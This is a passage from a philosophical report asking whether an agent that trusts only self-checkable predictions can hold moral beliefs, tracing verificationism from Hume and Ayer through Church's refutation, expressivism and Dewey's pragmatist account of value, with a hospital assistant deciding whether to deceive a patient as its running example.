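# Can an agent that trusts only predictions it can check itself come to hold moral and other normative beliefs?

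## The question and the terms it needs

Empiricists hold that knowledge of the world comes from experience. Some have concluded from this that one should accept a claim only so far as one can test it against one's own later experience. This report calls that policy the checking rule, and any agent that follows it, human or artificial, a checking agent. A checking agent believes that a kettle is hot because it expects to feel heat when it touches the kettle, and it gives up the belief if it feels none. The rule appealed to some philosophers in the twentieth century, and it now appeals to some designers of artificial intelligence (AI), who want machines that can find and correct their own mistakes.

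The rule of trusting only predictions one can check oneself is hard to apply to moral beliefs. Anyone can say what to expect if a kettle is hot, but it is much less clear what anyone should expect to see, hear or feel if lying is wrong.

Suppose a patient on a hospital ward asks about her test result, and an assistant has seen that it is bad. The assistant, which may be a person or a piece of software, follows the checking rule. It can tell her the truth, or it can tell her a comforting falsehood and let her sleep. Could it come to believe the claim "it would be wrong to deceive her", and could it ever know it?

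### Three versions of the checking rule

On the *meaning version* of the rule, a claim that nobody could check means nothing. This was the doctrine of the logical positivists, a philosophical movement that began in the 1920s. In 1936 Rudolf Carnap, one of its leaders, summarised the early form of the doctrine as the view that a sentence is meaningful if and only if it is verifiable, and that its meaning is the method of verifying it. Leitgeb (2023) quotes this summary in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion* and explains why Carnap moved on from it. No finite set of observations can establish a law about all bodies at all places and times, so requiring full verification would have made the laws of physics meaningless. Carnap instead accepted confirmation by degrees, and the checking rule includes the words "only so far as" to allow for degrees in the same way.

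Leitgeb's own repair uses probability. Take the sentences that a community already understands, and the set of probability assignments that its members could hold. A further sentence A has meaning for that community if, on at least one of those assignments P, learning some understood sentence B would change the probability of A:

P(A | B) ≠ P(A)

Let A be "it would be wrong to deceive her" and B be "she has asked for the truth". Many people would become more confident of A on learning B, so A would pass the repaired criterion for them. This works only if moral sentences can have probabilities. Leitgeb points out this assumption and leaves open whether normative language passes. He also concedes that the criterion lacks the force the positivists wanted, since a community with different probabilities will get a different answer.

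On the *knowledge version*, an uncheckable claim can be meaningful and even true, but nobody can know it. For example, whether the patient dreamt of the sea on some night twenty years ago is a clear question with an answer, but probably nobody can now find that answer out.

The *reliance version* is a policy that an agent should not rely on a claim it cannot check, whatever the claim means and even if others know it to be true. The reason is practical, since an agent that cannot detect an error in a belief cannot correct it. The computer scientist Sutton (2001) asked roughly this of machines in *Verification, The Key to AI*, although he put it in terms of knowledge. This version is the closest to the checking rule defined above.

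The choice of version matters to the patient. If the assistant cannot check the claim that it owes her honesty, then on the meaning version the claim gives it nothing to believe. On the knowledge version, it may correctly believe that deceiving her would be wrong, but it would not know this. On the reliance version, it must leave the claim out of its planning even if the claim is true. A hospital might find this last result the most worrying.

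According to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*, the positivists required only that a check be logically possible, not that anyone carry it out. A checking agent has to carry out the check itself, which is a much stricter requirement. It can use only the evidence that reaches it, though this can include what other people tell it.

### One claim at a time, or many together

Few claims can be tested one at a time, as the rule has assumed so far. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, pointed out in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis in physics yields a prediction only when combined with many other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that something in the group is false but not which thing. Kyle Stanford, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*,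 illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and the search for an eighth led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

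Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the point from physics to all beliefs. He wrote that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". A person can keep any statement by making large enough changes to their other beliefs.

This loosens the checking rule considerably and puts moral claims in the same position as claims about Mercury. By itself, "it would be wrong to deceive her" predicts nothing that the assistant could observe. Combined with "people resent those who wrong them" and "she will find out", it predicts that she will resent being deceived. If the assistant lies and no resentment follows, it may conclude that the lie was not wrong, but it may equally conclude that she has not found out yet or that she is unusually forgiving.

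This may be too easy. "Patients resent people who lie to them" predicts the resentment just as well without mentioning wrongness, so it is unclear whether a successful prediction supports the moral claim at all. Even within science, philosophers dispute how far the success of a whole theory supports each of its parts. *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* argues that it does so only under certain conditions, and that there is little reason to think present science meets all of them. A checking agent that tests its beliefs in bulk therefore needs some account of which ones a successful prediction supports.

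### Knowledge and normative belief

The traditional account of knowledge has three conditions. To know that the result is bad, the assistant must believe that it is bad, the result must in fact be bad, and the assistant must have good grounds for the belief. The third condition is meant to exclude luck. Without it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* puts it, a true belief "may as well be a lucky guess". In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief but, intuitively, lacks knowledge. A familiar case of this kind is reading the right time off a stopped clock. PhilPapers' *The Gettier Problem* describes many attempts to mend the account and many arguments that those attempts fail. Justified true belief is close enough to knowledge for this report. The knowledge version of the checking rule is the claim that only checks supply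 good grounds for belief.

A *normative belief* is a belief that something is good or bad, right or wrong, or a reason for or against an act or a belief. Philosophers usually mark out the normative by lists of words. Matthew Lutz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), sets "good", "bad", "right", "wrong" and "reason" against descriptive terms such as "pink", "shiny" and "pleasurable". The border is not tidy. "Cruel" and "brave" seem to describe and to judge at once, and one could argue over "deceive". (Frank Jackson's proposal, which Lutz reports, is to count every doubtful term as normative.)

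Some normative beliefs are epistemic rather than moral. An *epistemic norm* is a standard for belief, such as "proportion belief to evidence". The checking rule is also an epistemic norm because it governs what an agent should accept, and it is fair to ask what observation would confirm it.

Claims about what to do also divide into two kinds, and the difference matters a great deal to a checking agent. A *conditional ought* is a claim about what an agent should do given some aim, as in "to keep her trust, tell her the truth". Most of that claim is an ordinary prediction. The assistant can check it by comparing patients who heard the truth with patients who heard comforting falsehoods, and counting how many in each group still trust the staff a month later. An *unconditional ought* applies whatever the agent's aims are. "Do not deceive her" is usually meant to apply even to an assistant that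 cares nothing for her trust.

Some philosophers doubt that there are unconditional reasons. Reasons internalists, as PhilPapers' *Meta Ethics* calls them, hold that a consideration is a reason for an agent only if it is suitably connected to what motivates the agent, or would motivate the agent after ideal deliberation. Reasons externalists deny this. If the internalists are right, a checking agent that had learned all about its own motives and the consequences of its acts would be much closer to knowing its reasons than if the externalists are right.

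### Four positions on moral facts

Whether the assistant can know that deception is wrong depends partly on whether there is anything to know. We can distinguish four main positions on that second question.

*Naturalism* in ethics is the view that moral facts are natural facts, which can in principle be studied empirically. A simple naturalist might hold that goodness is pleasure, in the same way that water is H2O.

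*Non-naturalism* is the view that moral facts exist but are not natural facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Non-Naturalism*, Michael Ridge describes it very roughly as the idea that moral philosophy is independent of the natural sciences.

*Non-cognitivism* is the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. A. J. Ayer held that saying "stealing money is wrong" is much like saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.

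*Error theory* is the view that moral statements are meant to describe moral facts but are never true, because there are no such facts. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, compares the error theorist with an atheist, who understands what believers assert about God but thinks it untrue.

Naturalism and non-naturalism are usually forms of moral realism. According to Sayre-McCord's *Moral Realism*, realists hold that moral claims report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Facts that depend on people's attitudes complicate this classification. Joyce gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think but whose value of $1,000 depends on what they think. If wrongness is like the diamond's value, then moral facts exist and an observer could discover them by studying people. Lutz does not count this view as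 naturalism, while Joyce allows that it can be. It counts under the definition above because a checking agent could in principle study such facts.

### Predictions that might stand in for the moral claim

The natural move for a checking agent is to replace the moral claim with a prediction that it can test. For "it would be wrong to deceive her" there are at least five candidates:

- She will object if she learns of the lie.
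- Observers will condemn it.
- She will be worse off for it.
- A fully informed person would reject it.
- The hospital will penalise the assistant.

One way to try them is to ask of each whether someone could believe the prediction, with no confusion about the words, and still doubt the moral claim. (G. E. Moore made this kind of question famous in 1903 with his open question argument.)

Her objection is a doubtful substitute for the lie's wrongness. Patients object to injections and to being woken early, and few people conclude that the nurses are doing wrong. She may also die without learning of the lie, and so never object, but someone who thinks the lie wrong is unlikely to change their mind because of that.

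Condemnation by observers draws on more people but has the same weakness. Richmond Campbell notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* that until recently the dominant view in the United States and Europe was that homosexuality is morally impure, and that the dominant view now is that it is not. A good forecaster of opinion would have correctly predicted condemnation in the earlier period and acceptance in the later one, but someone can accept both forecasts and still deny that gay sex was ever wrong.

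Harm looks more promising, but showing that the lie harmed her would not settle whether it was wrong. Suppose she missed several weeks of treatment because of it. Most people would take that as a strong reason against the lie, but someone could accept that it harmed her and still doubt that it was wrong, perhaps because she had begged the staff in advance to keep bad news from her. Others would call the lie wrong even if it did her only good. Checking whether she is "worse off" also requires a measure. The assistant can count days survived or ask her to rate her pain, but choosing those measures over others is already a judgment about what is good for her.

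The fully informed person comes closest, I think most readers will feel, and is also the hardest to observe, since nobody is fully informed.

The assistant can only approximate the test, for instance by asking former patients who now know everything about their own cases. A doubter can still ask why this person's rejection should settle the matter. Someone who knows every fact might be callous, or might reject the lie only because it was clumsy. Adding "and decent" to the description of the person would answer the doubter, but it would bring back a moral word that the prediction was meant to replace.

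The penalty is the easiest of the five to check, but it is the worst substitute because a badly run ward might penalise the assistants who tell the truth.

So the doubt is possible in every case, but this does not show that wrongness is something over and above all five. People once knew that a glass held water and could still doubt that it held H2O, even though water is H2O. Similarly, a naturalist can accept that each doubt makes sense and still hold that one of the predictions, or some mixture of them, picks out what wrongness is. But a checking agent that has confirmed the harm still needs a further belief that connects harm with wrongness, and more observations of harm do not test that connection.

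### Four achievements

*Predicting moral opinion* is the least demanding of the achievements that are easily mistaken for moral knowledge. An assistant that can forecast who will condemn a lie, and how strongly, has learned facts about people, which it can check in the ordinary way. An anthropologist can do the same for a society whose morals she rejects. On many subjects, a forecast of expert opinion would be nearly as good as knowledge of the subject. Most people, for example, simply believe what astronomers tell them about stars. But Wedgwood (2012) observes in *Moral epistemology* that people rarely defer to others in this way on moral questions.

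*Having moral attitudes* is a different matter, since an agent could have them and still be very bad at forecasting opinion. Philosophers often distinguish attitudes from beliefs by what should change when the mind and the world do not match. If the assistant believes that the patient is asleep and she is awake, the belief should change. If it disapproves of lying and a colleague lies, it can keep disapproving and will try to change the colleague's behavior. Many philosophers also hold that a sincere moral judgment must bring some motivation. Campbell sets out this view as one premise of an argument that moral judgments are not beliefs.

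*Holding true moral beliefs* requires the assistant to believe that deceiving her would be wrong, not just disapprove of it, and the belief must be true. It can be true by luck. An assistant that copied its beliefs from a leaflet, with no way to tell a good leaflet from a bad one, would hold true moral beliefs if the leaflet happened to be right.

*Having moral knowledge* also requires grounds, and an agent that accepts only what it can check has to get them from checks. The positions on moral facts differ on which of the four achievements are possible. If non-cognitivism is true in its plain form, the assistant can predict opinion and have attitudes but nothing more (though some non-cognitivists, Campbell notes, use a thinner notion of truth that lets them speak of true moral beliefs). If error theory is true, it can also have moral beliefs, but all of them are untrue. Naturalists and non-naturalists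 can allow all four achievements, but they need to explain how an agent would get from one to the next. A hospital could test an assistant's forecasts and watch its conduct for years, find no fault in either, and still not know whether the assistant believed that anything was wrong.

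## How the verification criterion excluded ethics, 1739 to the present

### Hume on "is" and "ought"

An assistant that has confirmed that its lie caused harm still lacks a belief connecting harm with wrongness. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described this gap in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morals start with statements about what is and move without comment to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others".

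His complaint concerns deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. "The lie made her miss three weeks of treatment" does not guarantee "the lie was wrong", because someone can accept the first and deny the second without contradiction. Adding a premise such as "it is wrong to make a patient miss treatment" would complete the deduction, but that premise is already moral. "No-Ought-From-Is" is the usual slogan for this point, according to Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*.

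The slogan is hard to state exactly. From "the result is bad" it follows that either the result is bad or deceiving her would be wrong. If that either-or sentence counts as moral, a moral conclusion has followed from a plain fact. If it does not, we can combine it with another non-moral sentence, "the result is not bad", and deduce that deceiving her would be wrong. The logician Arthur Prior published a puzzle of this kind in 1960. The assistant can't learn any ethics this way, though. Its only ground for the either-or sentence is the bad result, which it would have to give up to accept "the result is not bad".

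Even if no "ought" can be deduced from an "is", that does not rule out evidence for moral claims. Physicists reasonably treat tracks in a detector as evidence for electrons, although no list of tracks entails that electrons exist. An agent that checks predictions accepts claims by degrees, so the fact that an act causes harm could in principle make it more probable that the act is wrong, without entailing it.

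Two of Hume's other arguments go further. He asked the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, passions and thoughts, he wrote, but no further fact that is the vice. The reader finds the vice only by looking inward, in a feeling of disapproval. He also argued that morality cannot come from reason alone, because moral judgments move people to act and reason alone never does.

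Read literally, Hume's view would make moral claims quite easy to check. He wrote that calling an act vicious means only that one feels blame when contemplating it, and the assistant, if it feels anything, could find out by introspection whether it feels blame. He added that the only feelings that count are those that arise when we consider a character in general and set our own interest aside. But the assistant would be checking a fact about itself, and a colleague who felt no blame could report that just as truthfully.

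### Moore's open question

In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore argued that no definition of "good" in other terms could be right, whether it mentioned feelings, pleasure or anything else. Verbeek, in *Moore's Open Question Argument*, sets out the opening steps formally. With "pleasant" as the example, the whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "pleasant".
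2. Then "this pleasant thing is good" means no more than "this pleasant thing is pleasant".
3. So anyone who asks whether a pleasant thing is good has misunderstood the words.
4. But people who understand the words perfectly well do ask this.
5. So "good" does not mean the same as "pleasant".

Moore thought the same steps would defeat any other definition. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) tried them on a subtler definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. We can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and this does not seem to be a question about another layer of desires. He concluded that goodness, like yellow, is a simple property with no parts and so cannot be defined.

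The best-known reply is that step 5 is about meanings, while Moore wanted a conclusion about properties. Learning that water is H2O was informative because the two terms differ in meaning but refer to the same thing, and "good" could likewise refer to a natural property. A different reply targets step 4. Competent speakers can doubt even a correct definition if it is complicated enough, as attempts to define "knowledge" show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* calls this difficulty the paradox of analysis.

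I think the first reply succeeds, but it gives the assistant only a possibility. Chemists had jars of water to experiment on and agreed well enough about which jars held water. The assistant would need a comparable way to pick out cases of wrongness and then discover what those cases had in common.

### Ayer's elimination

A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* brought logical positivism to English readers. Ayer held that a meaningful statement is either true by definition or an empirical hypothesis, and he needed a test for the second kind. Like Carnap, he saw that requiring conclusive proof was too strict. In the first edition, he counted a statement as factual if, combined with other premises, it implied some observation that those premises alone did not.

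Moral statements threatened this scheme because they seem to be factual claims but don't seem to predict anything we could observe. Ayer addressed the problem by elimination in chapter 6 of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936).

Ayer first considered translating moral statements into empirical ones, which he admitted would have suited him very well. A utilitarian might say that "right" means "producing the greatest happiness", and a subjectivist might say it means "generally approved of" or "approved of by me". Ayer rejected all three translations because one can say without contradicting oneself that an act would produce the greatest happiness and yet be wrong, that people generally approve of something that is not right, or that one sometimes approves of what is bad.

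Ayer allowed that we could invent a language in which moral words had empirical definitions, and that doing so might even be desirable. For example, a hospital could stipulate that for its assistant "wrong" means "likely to shorten a patient's life". Ayer would not have objected to this as a new use of the word, but he would have denied that it captured what the rest of us mean by it.

Ayer then considered the view that people know by intuition that some acts are wrong. He objected that what seems certain to one person can seem doubtful or false to another, and he could find no test that would decide between them. Two people who disagree about whether a kettle is hot can touch it, but two people whose moral intuitions conflict can only report how certain they feel. Moral statements are therefore unverifiable on the intuitionist's own account, so by Ayer's criterion they have no factual meaning.

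Ayer's own answer was emotivism, the form of non-cognitivism that says moral words express feelings. On this view, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. Moral words also arouse feelings and prompt action. Ayer thought that "it is your duty to tell the truth" works like a firm command, while "it is good to tell the truth" is hardly more than a suggestion.

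Ayer thought that moral judgments express the speaker's feelings without stating that the speaker has them. This differs from the subjectivism he had rejected, which treats moral judgments as statements about those feelings. For example, a yawn can express boredom, but it is not true or false as the statement "I am bored" is, and Ayer thought the same of moral judgments.

Moore had objected that subjectivism would make moral disputes impossible. If one person says that thrift is a virtue and another that it is a vice, and each is only reporting a feeling, both may be right. Ayer saw that his own theory had a similar consequence and accepted it, writing that "one really never does dispute about questions of value". He thought that apparent moral disputes are about facts, such as someone's motives or the effects of an act. We hope that an opponent who comes to agree with us about the facts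 will also come to share our attitude, and this often happens among people with similar upbringings. Ayer thought that when it does not, we have no arguments left and resort to abuse.

Suppose the assistant and a nurse disagree about the comforting lie. They can argue about whether the patient will find out, whether she will sleep better, and whether she asked for the truth. Ayer's account fits most of that conversation well. It fits less well if they agree on these facts and the nurse still wonders whether her own attitude is mistaken, because she seems to be asking a question and Ayer's theory implies that there is none to ask.

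Ayer's argument by elimination also has a gap. He thought "naturalistic" theories and intuitionism were commonly supposed to be the only two options, but he refuted naturalism only as a claim about meaning. If wrongness is a natural property in the way that water is H2O, moral statements can be empirical even though none of the translations Ayer considered is correct.

### Schlick's empirical ethics

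Moritz Schlick, unlike some other positivists, still treated ethics as a factual subject. He led the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists whose meetings Ayer attended in early 1933. In *Problems of Ethics*, first published in German in 1930, he argued that the central question of ethics is why people act morally. This is a question about causes, so it belongs to psychology.

Schlick based his account of moral conduct on a law of motivation. When several ideas of what to do compete in a person's mind, the person acts on the one that is most pleasant or least unpleasant to think of. He concluded that people act morally because they find the thought of doing so attractive, and that psychologists can study how they come to find it attractive. He also treated the content of morality as a matter of fact. He held that a society calls conduct good when it believes the conduct will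 promote its welfare, and demands such conduct for that reason. He thought we can justify a particular rule by a more general one, but can only explain why people hold the most general rules.

Ayer agreed with Schlick that psychologists and sociologists could study moral habits and their causes, and he thought a science of ethics could do nothing else. But Schlick thought that a researcher who established what a society demands, and why, would learn what "good" means there. Ayer thought the researcher would learn only about people's feelings, because one can say without contradiction that a society demands something bad.

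A checking agent could do a great deal with Schlick's ethics. It could survey the ward, work out which rules people enforce and which benefits they expect from them, and then test whether the benefits arrive. It might discover that a rule against telling patients bad news makes them more anxious, contrary to what everybody believed. If the ward cared about anxiety, this would be a good reason to change the rule. But the agent could not discover in this way that the ward cared about the wrong things. (John Dewey, whose theory of valuation set out to test ends as well as means, thought that inquiry could do more than this.)

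### How the criterion failed

Every sentence passes Ayer's 1936 test because, as Isaiah Berlin pointed out, the test places no limit on the other premises. Let S be any sentence and O an observation sentence such as "it is raining". With "if S then O" as the extra premise, S entails O. The premise alone does not entail O, so S passes.

In the second edition, in 1946, Ayer restricted the extra premises and required a statement with factual meaning to be either directly or indirectly verifiable. A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with other observation statements it entails an observation statement that they do not entail alone. It is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of those premises must be definitional, directly verifiable or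 already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review, showed that the new test also lets everything in. The University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a lecture handout, works through the proof. Take three observation sentences, none of which entails another. Let O₁ be "the kettle is hot", O₂ "the lamp is on" and O₃ "it is raining". Let S be the sentence that Ayer most needed to keep out here, "it would be wrong to deceive her". Now form the sentence

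N = (¬O₁ ∧ O₂) ∨ (O₃ ∧ ¬S)

In words, either the kettle is not hot and the lamp is on, or it is raining and it would not be wrong to deceive her.

N is directly verifiable. If we add O₁, the first half of N is false, so the second half must be true, and O₃ follows. O₃ does not follow from O₁ alone.

If N and S are both true, the second half of N is false, so the first half must be true, and O₂ follows. If O₂ does not follow from N alone, then S is indirectly verifiable, because adding it to a directly verifiable premise yields a new observation.

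In the remaining case, O₂ does follow from N alone, so it also follows from each half of N, including O₃ ∧ ¬S. O₂ does not follow from O₃ alone, so ¬S is needed to derive it, which makes ¬S directly verifiable. A sentence has factual meaning if its negation does, so S meets the criterion in this case too.

Carl Hempel had a simpler objection. The sentence "it is raining and it would be wrong to deceive her" entails that it is raining, so it passes the test. The moral half then passes too, unless we accept that a meaningful sentence can have a meaningless part.

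Quine's argument, that claims face experience only together, explains why repairs of this kind were unlikely to work. If any observation could bear on any sentence, given suitable changes elsewhere in a person's beliefs, then no test can go through sentences one at a time and pick out those on which no observation bears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, Ayer himself accepted that scientists test a theory as a whole and have some freedom in choosing which part to revise. He went on thinking that evidence and meaning are closely connected, but he came to hold that a satisfactory criterion would have to wait for a satisfactory account of confirmation. (Critics also asked whether the criterion could pass its own test, and a similar question arises for the checking rule as a norm.)

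### What survives as a policy for trust

The checking rule is a policy for what to rely on and does not need a definition of meaning, so many of these failures barely affect it. For example, no finite list of observations could prove the sentence "every illness has a cure", because there may always be another illness, and none could refute it, because an undiscovered cure may always exist. It was absurd to call the sentence meaningless for that reason, but an agent could reasonably avoid staking a patient's life on it.

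Berlin's trick also fails against an agent that keeps track of probabilities. Suppose the assistant sees that it is raining and so accepts "if it would be wrong to deceive her, then it is raining", in the logician's sense in which a conditional is true whenever its second half is. O alone entails this conditional, so learning both is the same as learning O. If the assistant regards rain as irrelevant to the ethics of lying, then

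P(S | O and "if S then O") = P(S | O) = P(S)

and the moral claim has gained nothing.

Church's sentence provides no support either. The only way to establish N by observation alone is to see that the kettle is not hot and the lamp is on. The assistant then already knows that the lamp is on, so deriving that fact again using S tests nothing. Seeing the rain makes Hempel's combined sentence more probable, but only because it confirms the half about rain.

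Quine's point is more damaging, because these replies all depend on what the assistant already takes to be relevant. An assistant that starts out believing that harmful acts are usually wrong will become more confident that an act was wrong when it observes that the act caused harm. If another assistant starts out believing that harm has no bearing on wrongness, the same observation will not change its confidence, even though both have followed the rule.

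Physicists also start from background beliefs, but observation can reveal their mistakes. Astronomers who believed in the planet Vulcan searched for it and failed to find it. It is not obvious what similar failure could reveal a mistake in the second assistant's belief about harm. Unless wrongness makes some difference that the assistant can observe, that belief, if mistaken, can last forever.

### Moral words in longer sentences

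Ayer's criterion failed, but it does not follow that emotivism is false. Someone could reject the criterion and still think that moral judgments express attitudes, perhaps because they accept Hume's argument about motivation. The objection that did most to shape later versions of the view came from the English philosopher Peter Geach, who asked how emotivists could explain an ordinary inference. His example, from 1965, was in substance this:

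- If it is bad to torment the cat, then it is bad to make your little brother torment it.
- It is bad to torment the cat.
- So it is bad to make your little brother torment it.

The inference is valid. An emotivist can say that the second line expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat. But the same words in the first line do not express this, since someone who enjoys tormenting cats can accept that line. If the words change meaning between the two lines, the inference should be invalid, like concluding that a river bank lends money because banks do. This *embedding problem* also arises for questions, negations, and thoughts such as "I wonder whether lying is wrong".

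Simon Blackburn proposed that the first line expresses an attitude to other attitudes. Someone who accepts it approves of moving from disapproval of tormenting the cat to disapproval of involving your brother. If someone accepts both premises but does not disapprove of involving the brother, their attitudes clash by their own standards. Blackburn called this a "fractured sensibility".

Critics replied that a clash of attitudes is not a contradiction. "It is raining but I don't believe it" is a very odd thing to say, but it could well be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* sets out a further difficulty, with negation. There are three different ways to put a "not" into "the assistant believes that lying is wrong":

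- The assistant does not believe that lying is wrong.
- The assistant believes that not lying is wrong.
- The assistant believes that lying is not wrong.

If believing that lying is wrong is just disapproving of lying, then an assistant without that belief simply doesn't disapprove of lying, and an assistant that believes not lying is wrong disapproves of not lying. This leaves no attitude that could count as believing that lying is permissible.

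Allan Gibbard's account handles both problems more systematically. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) he described a normative judgment by the combinations it rules out, each pairing a complete way the world might be with a complete system of norms that forbids, permits or requires acts. If we read "bad" as "forbidden", the first premise of Geach's example rules out every pair whose norms forbid tormenting the cat but permit getting your little brother to torment it. The second premise rules out every pair whose norms permit tormenting the cat. The norms in every remaining pair forbid both acts, so the conclusion follows. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003) Gibbard replaced the norms with plans for what to do in every possible circumstance.

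This also separates an undecided assistant, which has not ruled out the norms that forbid lying, from a permissive one, which has. But the notation does not explain which state of mind counts as ruling out a norm, or how it differs from simply not accepting one. James Dreier has suggested that non-cognitivists might explain such cases if they could distinguish indifference from indecision, and that they might use preferences to do so.

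### Earning talk of truth and knowledge

Blackburn's larger project is *quasi-realism*, which tries to show that people who merely express attitudes may still "earn the right" to speak as realists do. Schwarz gives an example of how this differs from Ayer's view. Ayer denied that it is true that eating people is wrong, while quasi-realists want to be able to say that it is true.

One way for quasi-realists to call moral claims true is to adopt a modest theory of truth, on which calling a sentence true just repeats or endorses it. If I may say that lying is wrong, I may also say that it is true that lying is wrong. This seems too easy on its own. Dreier imagines speakers who greet Bob with "Hiyo, Bob!" and later say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical, and we can put "it is true that" in front of it, but we still don't know what "if Bob is hiyo, then there is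 a dingo about" means. Quasi-realists therefore also need an account of inference like Blackburn's or Gibbard's.

They also need to make sense of error. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) describes the standard account, on which doubting your own moral judgment means fearing that it would not survive improvements in your information or thinking. The nurse who wondered whether her attitude was mistaken can therefore ask whether she would still approve of the lie if she had sat with more patients afterwards, or had thought about it when she was less tired.

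Expressivists can treat knowledge similarly. To say that someone knows that lying is wrong is partly to endorse relying on their judgment, and expressivists can explain endorsement. Blackburn wrote that ethical knowledge, if it exists, is a "matter of knowing how to act" more than of knowing that something is the case (quoted in Lacewing 2016).

This view is attractive for a checking agent. The agent could come to disapprove of deceiving patients without detecting a moral fact, and if the view is right, it would have missed nothing. The checking rule would allow this disapproval, since the rule governs which claims to accept and disapproval is not a claim about the world. For the same reason, the rule would also allow an agent to approve of deceiving patients.

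The agent would also need to keep its attitudes from distorting its forecasts. Suppose it believes that if deceiving the patient is wrong, the senior nurse will not do it. It then comes to disapprove of deceiving the patient and concludes that the nurse will not do so. If its moral judgment is only an attitude, a change of attitude has produced a prediction about the nurse. Cian Dorr argued in 2002 that non-cognitivists must approve of such reasoning even though it is a kind of wishful thinking. Some philosophers reply that whatever solves the embedding problem will also solve this one. Mark van Roojen disagrees, because logic can show that a set of judgments is inconsistent without showing which one to give up, and that choice should depend on evidence.

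Another difficulty is that confidence in a moral judgment is separate from how serious the wrong is. The assistant may be almost certain that a small lie is slightly wrong, but quite unsure whether withholding a diagnosis is gravely wrong. Michael Smith has pointed out that desires vary in strength and stability. If a desire's strength represents how much the wrong matters, and its stability represents how well the judgment holds up under new information, no feature of the desire is left to represent how certain the assistant is.

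The assistant can still test whether its disapproval survives more experience by reading more cases and talking to patients who learned of a lie years later. If the disapproval survives, a quasi-realist who shares it may be willing to say that the assistant knows that deceiving her would be wrong. A callous assistant could run the same test and find that its indifference also survived. The quasi-realist would say that this assistant was mistaken, and would be expressing an attitude in saying so.

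## Value judgments as predictions: Dewey and C. I. Lewis, 1913 to the 1950s

### Liking something and judging it good

If attitudes predict nothing that could turn out false, a callous assistant can stay indifferent however much experience it has. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that value judgments do predict something, and in writings from 1913 onwards he argued that people can test them by acting on them and seeing how they like the results.

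Dewey distinguished *valuing* from *evaluating*. To value something is to like or dislike it in a way that includes a tendency to act. An infant that turns toward a voice or swats at a fly is valuing, although it may not know what it is doing. To evaluate something is to ask whether one ought to value it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a child who sees an ice cream and shouts "goody!" The shout expresses a liking, which is roughly what Ayer thought moral judgments do. Saying "I like ice cream" reports a liking, which is what the subjectivists thought moral judgments do. On Dewey's view, neither remark is a value judgment. That comes only when the child or a parent asks whether the ice cream is worth having.

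The answer to that question has a conditional form:

If one did A, consequences C would follow, and someone would value C.

The encyclopedia's short version is "try it, you'll like it". Who the "someone" is matters little when a person chooses a dessert, but a great deal when an act affects other people.

Dewey (1929), in *The Construction Of Good*, explained the same idea by distinguishing "satisfying" from "satisfactory". Someone who calls a thing satisfying reports how it feels now, while someone who calls it satisfactory says that it will do, which Dewey wrote "involves a prediction". He drew the same distinction between "that thing has been eaten" and "that thing is edible". People have eaten poisonous mushrooms, but to call a mushroom edible is to predict what it will do to anyone who eats it.

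### How the test works

Dewey thought that people start to make value judgments when a habit runs into trouble. Suppose a woman eats ice cream out of habit. She notices that she gets a stomach ache afterwards, and eventually finds that the ice cream causes it because she is lactose-intolerant. Until then she had no reason to evaluate her liking for ice cream.

She considers giving up ice cream, taking pills that prevent the symptoms, or buying a lactose-free kind. She imagines each option in some detail and arrives at predictions such as "if I buy the lactose-free kind, I will have no pain and will enjoy it just as much". Then she buys some and eats it.

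Her prediction can fail in two ways. She may still get a stomach ache, which would show that she was wrong about the cause or about the product. Or she may have no pain but find that the substitute tastes of chalk. Only the second failure would show a mistake about value. C. I. Lewis, a younger American pragmatist, later drew the same distinction for action in general. As Eric Dayton explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, an act can fail because the expected result does not follow, or because it follows but lacks the value the agent expected.

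If the lactose-free kind tastes as good, the woman will probably decide that the pills are not worth the bother. She used to like ice cream without thinking about it, and she now likes a particular kind and can say why. Dewey called this a "liking for a reason". She should still hold the new judgment provisionally, because there may be something better that she hasn't tried or thought of.

### Revising the end as well as the means

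Dewey thought that describing the woman's case as ordinary reasoning about means left out an important part of what people do, which is to change their ends as they learn what those ends involve. On that description, she wanted a pleasant dessert without pain and found out how to get it, so she has learned only a conditional ought.

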